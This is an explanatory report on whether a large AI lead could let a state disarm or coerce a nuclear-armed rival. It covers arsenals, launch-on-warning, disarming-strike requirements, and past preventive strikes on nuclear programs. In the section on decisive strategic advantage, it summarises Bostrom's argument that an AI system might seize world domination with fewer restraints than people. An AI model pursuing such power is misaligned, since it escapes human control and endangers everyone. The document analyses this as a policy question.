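# Could a large lead in AI let one state coerce or disarm a nuclear-armed regime?

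## What do deterring, coercing and disarming a nuclear-armed state mean?

Nuclear deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by threatening it with nuclear attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since August 1945. Many strategists also think the weapons make it very hard for outsiders to overthrow a government that has them, or to coerce it on anything it considers vital.

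Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether that protection will last. An *AI lead* is the gap between two states in the AI they can use and in what they can build with it. A state with a large enough lead might find a rival's missiles, block their launch or shoot them down. It might also gradually weaken the rival government without doing anything that would prompt a nuclear launch. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours that while nuclear deterrence holds, even very large economic and military gains from AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another completely. He argued that such gains could allow this if AI undermines deterrence.

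### The nine arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The table classifies governments using *Democracy Report 2026* (V-Dem Institute, 2026), which separates closed autocracies from electoral autocracies, where elections take place but fall short of democratic standards.

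| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Main means of delivery | Government in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Electoral autocracy |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | Silos, submarines, bombers | Electoral democracy |
| China | 34 | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Closed autocracy |
| France | 280 | 290 | Submarines, fighter aircraft | Democracy |
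| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | Submarines | Democracy |
| India | 12 | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines | Electoral autocracy |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft | Electoral autocracy |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, probably submarines | Electoral democracy |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | Land-based missiles | Closed autocracy |

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states are autocracies on this classification. Together they hold about 56 percent of the world's usable warheads, and Russia has four fifths of that share. The five include India, whose government disputes ratings of this kind. Without India, the count is four.

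These figures vary considerably in reliability. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) base the American figure on totals that Washington has declassified, but they call several of the others highly uncertain. North Korea has probably made enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads and assembled around 60. No public evidence shows that it has a working warhead for a missile that could reach the United States. China's stockpile grew by about 20 warheads during 2025, and the US Defense Department predicted in 2022 that it would reach about 1,000 by 2030.

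No treaty now limits the size of any of these arsenals. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits informally. The expiry left the two countries without a ceiling for the first time in decades, according to *New START* (Sobhan, 2026), a Deutsche Welle report. In December, the Arms Control Association complained in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations were under way, and that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had promised only "a dialogue" when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that arms control designed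 for two superpowers can work for three nuclear peers. No agreement therefore stops a state that fears losing its deterrent from building more weapons.

### Second-strike capability

An arsenal's size matters less than what it can do after an attack. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would not accept. While two rivals both have this capability, a first strike by either would be suicidal. A *counterforce strike* targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and launch systems rather than its cities. It is a *disarming strike* if it leaves the victim unable to retaliate meaningfully. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke alongside Winter-Levy, described two other ways to prevent meaningful retaliation. An attacker could disable *nuclear command and control*, meaning the people, procedures, sensors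 and communications needed to order and carry out a launch, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever survives an attack.

Each type of force survives, when it does, for a different reason.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Any state with satellites can find silos, so their protection comes from their strength and number. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, with one warhead on each. An attacker that aimed two warheads at every silo would use 800, about half of what Russia has on all its ballistic missiles, to destroy 400. The exchange favors the attacker when each missile in a silo carries many warheads that can strike separate targets. Russia's 40 oldest heavy missiles can carry up to ten each, so 80 attacking warheads might destroy as many as 400. Kristensen and Korda assign about 150 warheads to China's 320 new silo launchers, so an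 attacker unable to tell loaded silos from empty ones would have to hit them all.

Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. They survive by moving and by hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels. A launcher in its garrison is much easier to destroy than a silo. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers, and China has about 130 for intercontinental missiles. The United States has none, and Winter-Levy says this is because the American public would not tolerate them on its highways.

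Submarines on patrol are the most survivable nuclear forces, because the oceans are vast and seawater blocks radar. Submarines in port or in overhaul don't have this protection. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, though Kristensen and Korda's estimates imply that American submarines usually carry 80 to 100, which is still enough to destroy a country's major cities. At any given moment, Britain's whole deterrent may be a single submarine at sea with about 40 warheads.

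Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, and Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian ones at their bases in 2025. But crews can take off on warning of an attack, and a leader can still call them back.

How a state stores its warheads also affects how hard it is to disarm. Pakistan and Israel apparently keep their warheads apart from their missiles. China and India mostly do too, although they seem to be changing this practice. After an attack, such a state would need surviving warheads, surviving launchers and enough working roads and radios to bring them together. Russia and the United States have less of this problem. Because they have a mix of forces, an attacker would also have to solve several unrelated technical problems within the same hour.

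### From warning to launch

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile launched from a submarine close offshore can take much less. A state that wants to retaliate before impact has only that long to launch its own missiles.

Infrared satellites first detect the heat of the rocket engines. The US Defense Department believes that China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then track the missiles as they climb into view. Russia and the United States require both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before authorizing retaliation, since a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Officers judge how large the attack is and where it is heading, then brief the person with the authority to launch, who decides whether to retaliate. A launch order includes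 codes that prove it is genuine, and the crews check these before firing.

*Launch on warning* means launching retaliation when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they land. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with what is left. States with many missiles in silos risk losing them if they wait, and Russia and the United States have long defended their high alert levels for this reason. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads stand on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China appears to be building a similar system and has practiced firing before an enemy's missiles arrive. It also repeated in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is compatible with that pledge as long as the warning is true, but a leader who launched on a false alarm would start a nuclear war by striking first.

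An attacker accurate enough to destroy every silo could still hit empty ones if the other state launched its missiles first. To prevent that, the attacker would have to strike before the state's leaders could decide to launch, corrupt their warning of the attack, or stop the launch order from reaching the crews. Some states have prepared for a blocked order. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, notes that Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for passing launch authority downward if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership.

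### Why doubtful retaliation still deters

Retaliation need not be certain to deter. Suppose an attacker values success at *G*, expects to lose *D* if the other side retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Attacking is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *D*. If losing several cities would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent is enough to make attacking not worthwhile. The attacker also has to trust its estimate of *p* without being able to rehearse the attack under real conditions. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably have some doubts about the system, and when retaliation would be so destructive, even a small doubt could be enough to deter an attack.

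The same inequality shows where deterrence could fail, because *G* includes whatever harm the attacker thinks it avoids by striking. A government convinced that its rival is about to attack, or about to acquire more dangerous capabilities, may accept a risk of retaliation that it would never accept for gain alone.

The defender's threat also has a weakness, because carrying it out gains the defender nothing once its country is in ruins, and nobody would believe the threat over a minor dispute. The usual answer comes from theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, whose view Winter-Levy summarized for 80,000 Hours. Instead of threatening deliberate suicide, a state can take steps that make a nuclear war or accident somewhat more likely, such as raising alert levels, and leave the other side to decide whether the dispute is worth that risk. Contests between nuclear powers then depend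 less on the balance of power, meaning wealth and weapons, than on the balance of resolve, meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk for it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's figure, and American conventional forces are far superior, but the United States still has limited leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough.

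This argument assumes that both sides can hurt each other. If an AI lead took away one side's ability to retaliate, that side's resolve would no longer deter the other. A partial loss is harder to assess. Suppose the weaker side could still destroy two cities, but could once have destroyed two hundred. On Schelling and Jervis's logic, the threat to two cities may be enough to deter the stronger side. Statistical studies of past nuclear crises disagree about whether leaders behave that way.

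### Four aims, four kinds of superiority

People who ask whether AI could "defeat" a nuclear power may have quite different goals in mind.

To disarm a state, an attacker must perform almost perfectly against all of its nuclear forces at once, though only for a few hours. How close to perfect depends heavily on the target. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of stockpiled warheads would leave Russia with about 44, China with six, and North Korea with, on average, fewer than one. This arithmetic is crude, because warheads do not survive independently of one another and a single missed submarine could carry dozens. But it shows that an AI lead large enough to disarm North Korea could be far too small to disarm China or Russia.

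Compelling a state on a single issue can take much less power than disarming it. *Compellence* uses threats to make a state change what it is doing, whereas deterrence uses them to stop it from acting. Compellence is generally harder than deterrence, since the target has to back down publicly and may then expect further demands. But a state that could shut its rival out of an essential technology might still win a trade dispute, because no government would start a nuclear war over tariffs. Winter-Levy places the limit of such pressure at a state's core interests, which include its territory and the survival of its regime.

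Changing the regime means exceeding that ceiling. Rulers who expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, have little reason to hold back, so their nuclear threats are most believable then. An invader would therefore need to disarm them or block their launch first, and would then still have to take over the country. *Political warfare* means weakening a government without open war, through propaganda, support for opponents, covert action and similar means. A state using it has to do serious damage to the regime while keeping each step too small or too deniable for the regime to answer with a nuclear weapon.

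A state can outlast a rival without being able to destroy any of its missiles. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Five years later the Soviet Union, which owned a very large part of that stockpile, dissolved without firing any of it. But the leading state has to keep its lead for years or decades, and it controls neither when the rival's government falls nor what kind of government follows. The rival also has time to copy or steal the leader's technology, or adapt to it. Some writers on AI expect a lead so large that no rival would have time to do this. They call it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every other state.

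## Why might a large AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

The argument that an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent has five premises:

1. AI speeds up military research and production.
2. One state gets far ahead of its rivals in AI.
3. Its gains reach the weapons, sensors and networks on which a rival's retaliation depends.
4. Those gains arrive before the rival can respond.
5. The leading state is willing to exploit them, by striking or by threatening to.

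Whether AI speeds up weapons work and whether the resulting systems can find a submarine or stop a warhead are mostly technical questions, while willingness to strike is a political one. The size of the lead and the speed of the rival's response are both technical and political, since they depend on engineering, espionage, budgets and bureaucracies.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If, for illustration, each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent. A sudden jump in AI would make several of the premises likely at once, which is why so much of the dispute is about how fast AI will advance.

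### The idea of a decisive strategic advantage

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2005 Bostrom described a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it.

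*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) is a post for an online reading group on the book. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another reader doubted that even the American atomic monopoly of the 1940s had been decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and might have survived losing a few cities too.

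Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that an AI lead of a couple of years would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thought a few months might be enough if AI improved explosively. In his account, superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argued that better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the opponent's country, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow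 this progress.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. This is good evidence about conventional war but much weaker evidence about deterrence, because a nuclear force that loses 99 percent of its warheads may still be able to destroy several cities. Aschenbrenner also cites the interception of 99 percent of the roughly 300 missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024, but this example has the same weakness. A country could tolerate the remaining 1 percent, about three weapons, only if none were nuclear.

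*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, discusses such inventions as "superweapons". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, combine its examples with Aschenbrenner's and with those of RAND, an American research organization. Their list includes:

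- new weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones
- defenses good enough to end mutual vulnerability
- cyberattacks that completely disable retaliation
- very large, closely coordinated drone swarms
- "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy
- automated industries that could build weapons in enormous numbers.

Few of these would disarm a rival by themselves. A new biological weapon would let the leading state harm its rival more, but the rival could still retaliate. The defenses and the cyberattacks would directly affect the rival's second-strike capability, as would drones if they could reach the launchers.

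Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put the same worry first among five national security problems posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. They described it as a first-mover advantage from the sudden emergence of "decisive wonder weapons". The political scientist James Fearon replies in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that such weapons are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's AI projects.

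### Faster research and cheaper weapons

The most detailed case for the first premise is in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The paper examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales took 21 to 22 percent, and building and launching rockets took the remaining 31 to 51 percent. The first two categories consist largely of intellectual work that AI might automate.

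On those figures, AI that did all the research and administration for free would cut total costs by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of building and launching to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that a component's price also includes its maker's research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Military products carry further costs for paperwork and security-cleared staff. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but it would require savings throughout the supply chain, and the accounts of two companies are weak evidence for that.

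Time is a separate constraint. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If design takes 80 percent of a missile program and flight tests take 20 percent, instant design would make the program only five times faster. Aschenbrenner describes a pace at least ten times today's, which would be possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up were no more than a tenth of the total.

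Software has fewer of these limits, and Pimpale's forecast for it already looks too late. He expected AI to complete multi-day programming tasks in the early 2030s, but the best models of 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Weapons also need factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions about how to use them. Fearon points out that the people making those decisions have conflicting interests and private information, which AI cannot remove however intelligent it becomes.

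### How long a lead would have to last

People who believe in a decisive lead expect AI to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and the gap between the leading state and its nearest rival keeps growing. If two states follow the same path seven months apart, the lag stays at seven months as progress speeds up, but the gap in capability widens because more progress happens in seven months. The lag grows only if the leader also has more computing power, keeps better secrets or holds its rival back.

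Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. He considers the United States and China the only states that could plausibly attempt a disarming strike through AI. If military technology advanced ten years per calendar year, a seven-month lead would amount to about six years of technology. Matching the coalition's advantage over Iraq would take a lead of two to three years.

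Leads in AI have so far been hard to hold. Amadori and colleagues record that Anthropic once told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. But in 2026 Pimpale found most of the leading laboratories at similar levels, which he attributes to researchers taking secrets with them when they change employers. He expects governments to stop these leaks once they treat AI as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win, feared that its laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their methods or finished models.

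The size of a lead also depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom's contemporaries could imagine a takeoff lasting hours or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Pimpale expects takeoff to last months or years with present methods, because their training runs are long. Several projects could then be going through takeoff at the same time, and none would be likely to get far ahead.

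In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy said the answer depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly a threatened state adapts. The threatened state also has to notice that something has changed. It could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but it might not see a program that extracts launcher positions from intelligence the United States already collects, which would leave it less time to adapt.

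Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the full set of weapons. A rival that stayed seven months behind would have equally good AI well before the leader finished building, although its own program would have started later. It could also enlarge its arsenal or sabotage the leader's AI projects in the meantime.

### Reaching the deterrent and using the advantage

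The third premise is easy to assume if one imagines an AI that can do anything. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and proposes some limits on what AI could do. It cannot break the laws of physics, predict the coin toss by which a general privately chooses a route, or give a trustworthy estimate of success for a unique operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no possibility of a real test.

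Pimpale responds by concentrating on weapons that people can already describe, since an AI would probably reach the easier inventions first. He notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. This approach makes the argument testable, but it leaves out any weapon that nobody has thought of.

Nuclear weapons are also less vulnerable to cyberattack than they might seem. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment, that missiles can work with 1950s technology, and that an attacker cannot hack weapons that are not on a network. An attacker would have a better chance against the systems that carry launch orders.

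The last premise, willingness, originally concerned machines as much as governments. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argued that much of what restrains people from seizing a decisive advantage would not restrain an artificial system. For example, a machine might be less wary than people are of staking everything it has on an even chance of doubling it. If a state kept control of its AI, its human leaders would still have to trust an attack that nobody had ever rehearsed.

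The leading state might prefer to win by threat alone. Pimpale observes that a threat works only if the rival knows what it faces, which gives it time to prepare. A secret capability gives no such warning, but it is useful only if the state uses it. The premises about timing and willingness are therefore hard to satisfy together, because the safest way to keep the rival from adapting leads to an actual nuclear war.

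### The case that deterrence survives

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because a defender can often restore an attacker's doubts with measures that are far from cutting-edge. They acknowledge that a very fast takeoff could change their answer.

Fearon also expects nuclear deterrence to survive a large AI lead. He likens the contest of resolve between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side's bid is the risk of nuclear war it will accept. North Korea can compete in such a contest even though it has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the American population. On this view, a state could use AI to multiply its wealth and still be no more able to invade a nuclear-armed country.

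Goldstein and Salib think that whether deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. If deterrence holds, the winner could fight proxy wars much more successfully, and a United States that had lost the race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. They are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right that deterrence would fail. They also expect states that fear losing their deterrent to take dangerous precautions, such as letting more people order a launch or rigging arsenals to fire automatically.

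Fear alone may be enough to make a government attack a rival to stop it from gaining a disarming capability, even if that capability was never technically possible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology.

### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six requirements that an attacker must meet simultaneously to overcome nuclear deterrence. He thinks cost, not physics, has kept attackers from meeting them.

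| Requirement | How AI might help, in Pimpale's account | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Finding software flaws that delay or confuse the warning; fast missiles fired from nearby submarines | Could cyber operations or killing the leadership prevent a launch? |
| Locate and destroy submarines | Cheaper radar and laser satellites; underwater drones | Could AI find submarines at sea? |
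| Locate and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Could AI find and destroy missiles on land? |
| Destroy all silos | Faster and more accurate missiles | Could an attacker hit the silos before the missiles leave? |
| Defend against surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Could missile defense stop what survives? |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Accurate, low-yield warheads that kill fewer civilians | Would a state able to disarm its rival do so? |

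Good missile defense would make the rest of the list easier. If an attack destroys a share *d* of a state's *N* warheads and defenses stop a share *m* of the remainder, an average of *N*(1 − *d*)(1 − *m*) will land. With 99 percent destroyed and 90 percent of the rest intercepted, about four of Russia's 4,400 stockpiled warheads would get through. For China's 620, the average is 0.6, which still leaves a 46 percent chance that at least one lands if each warhead's fate is independent of the others.

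Cheaper hardware only indirectly affects the nuclear taboo, leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale estimates that precise, low-yield weapons could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks governments would accept. That assumes the number of deaths is the main thing holding them back. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders after 1945 also held back because they did not want another war or to be seen as having started one.

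## Have states struck nuclear or near-nuclear rivals before?

Several governments have considered bombing a rival's nuclear program, and a few have done it. Outside an ongoing war, such an attack is usually a *preventive strike*, meant to stop a rival from gaining or enlarging a capability when the rival is not about to attack. In most of the cases below, the state considering an attack had much better aircraft and intelligence than its target, so the cases give some evidence of what a technological lead can do against nuclear facilities and weapons.

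The risk to an attacker depends on how advanced the target's nuclear weapons program is. A state with no weapon cannot retaliate with one if its reactor is destroyed. A state close to a weapon may have hidden nuclear material that survives the attack. A state with a deliverable arsenal can destroy cities if the attacker misses even a few warheads.

| Target | What it had | State considering attack | Outcome |
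|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Close to a first test | United States | No attack; China tested a bomb |
| China, 1969 | Small arsenal able to reach Soviet territory | Soviet Union | Threats, then border talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | No weapon; reactor not yet operating | Israel | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| North Korea, 1994 | Perhaps plutonium for one or two bombs | United States | No attack; a deal froze the reactor |
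| Syria, 2007 | No weapon; reactor nearly complete | Israel | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| North Korea, 2017 | Arsenal probably able to reach South Korea and Japan | United States | Threats, then a summit |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | No weapon; uranium close to weapons grade | Israel and the United States | Repeated attacks; no settlement |

### China before and after its first bomb

In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the American debate about stopping China's nuclear program. President Kennedy considered a Chinese bomb one of the gravest dangers he faced. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary options ranging from sabotage and blockade to conventional bombing and a nuclear strike. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the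 Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

A State Department study in April 1964 argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. China would have too few weapons to change the balance of power, and a strike would at best delay its nuclear program, because American intelligence might not have found every important site. On 15 September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of bombing the sites if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason.

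The doubts about intelligence were justified. Satellites had photographed the test site at Lop Nur, and in late August analysts judged that it could be ready within two months. But they expected China to use plutonium, thought it had too little, and concluded that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. The analysts had also mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. An attack based on their estimates could have used many of its bombs on a site that mattered much less than they believed.

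Five years later, the Soviet Union considered the same step against China, which already had nuclear weapons. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. By then China had conducted eight nuclear tests, including tests of a hydrogen bomb and of a warhead carried by a missile, and it probably had a few dozen weapons. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. A journalist with ties to Soviet intelligence then wrote in a London newspaper that an attack was possible.

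China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. They also agreed to border talks, largely out of fear of nuclear attack, according to Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010). The Soviet Union did not strike. China's warheads may have been part of the reason, but Moscow also risked a long land war against the world's most populous country and had no assurance that Washington would stay neutral. The threat may also have been a bluff.

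### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and all of them returned safely. Iraq was years away from a weapon. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. It wanted to attack before the reactor started up because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

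Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. The raid's defenders point out that Iraq had bought a large reactor fueled with weapons-grade uranium and never replaced it. Without a reactor, Iraq had to learn to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iraq had not produced a bomb by the Gulf War ten years later.

Critics doubt that Osirak was a practical route to a bomb. Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005) that the raid did little to delay Iraq. French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited it, so Iraq would have found it hard to divert material unnoticed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer went further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources to find that the program had drifted before 1981, with no clear order to build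 a weapon. Within months of the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run a secret enrichment program.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the program grew from about 400 people to 7,000 after the raid. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his testimony, and these numbers may be exaggerated. There is much better evidence that Saddam became more committed to the program. The raid probably made Iraq try harder while removing one possible route to a bomb, and nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

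The US-led air campaign of 1991 also missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear program. When the Gulf War began that January, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). After the war, UN inspectors found more than twenty. The coalition controlled the sky for weeks and could bomb almost anything it identified, but most of the program wasn't on its list. Inspectors on the ground then dismantled what the bombing had missed.

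### North Korea and Syria

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and the CIA thought North Korea might already have separated enough for one or two. The American defense secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the site from the air and was confident it would work. He did not recommend it, because he expected the attack to start a general war. Don Oberdorfer records in *The Two Koreas* (1997) that commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days.

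The United States held back from striking North Korea's reactor in 1994 mainly because of the North's conventional forces, including the artillery within range of Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and found a basis for talks, and a deal signed that October froze the reactor. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

By 2017 North Korea had nuclear weapons as well. That year it carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test and launched three intercontinental-range missiles. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and officials discussed a limited strike that might frighten North Korea without starting a war. When two members of Congress asked what disarming North Korea completely would involve, Rear Admiral Michael Dumont replied for the Joint Staff that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy every part of the nuclear program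 with complete certainty. The Congressional Research Service estimated that between 30,000 and 300,000 people could die in the first days of a war even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. Trump instead met Kim Jong Un in June 2018, and the arsenal continued to grow. North Korea still had its artillery, which could also have deterred a strike, so 2017 is weak evidence of how much protection nuclear weapons add.

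Syria was a much easier target. In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert. They showed a reactor that North Korea had helped to build and that resembled its own at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he declined because American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. The agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

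Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September. Israel said nothing about the strike in public, so President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without openly backing down. He denied that the building had been a reactor and never rebuilt it. Al Kibar is the clearest success among these cases. Syria had one critical building and needed foreign help to replace it, and Israel found the reactor before it started operating.

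### What makes an attack more likely

A list of well-known crises can mislead because it leaves out the many rivals that never considered attacking. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to correct for this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). Their data set covers pairs of states in each year from 1941 to 2000 and records whether one state attacked the other's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They tested which conditions made either outcome more likely.

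Three conditions did:

- The two states had recently fought each other.
- The state developing the weapon was highly autocratic.
- The two states' foreign policy interests diverged widely.

Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states are willing to attack despite serious consequences for themselves when a rival's bomb looks threatening enough. They found less support for the idea that the likely consequences deter governments from attacking.

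Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, so a few cases can strongly affect such results. "Serious consideration" is also easier to detect in states that open their archives, which may exaggerate how much more often the United States considered attacking than the Soviet Union did. Most of the attacks up to 2000, though not the one on Osirak, took place in wars already under way. These included Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant, Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s and the coalition's bombing of Iraq. The study also covers only programs, so it cannot measure how much a finished arsenal deters an attacker.

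In a second article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether such attacks work. They concluded that some had delayed the target's nuclear program, but that later attackers would struggle to repeat those successes because states had learned from Osirak to spread out their facilities and put them underground. Iran had done both, and it also met all three conditions in their first study.

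### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025 and quickly gained control of the air over much of the country. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, built to penetrate rock and concrete, on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. American cruise missiles hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran replied by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days.

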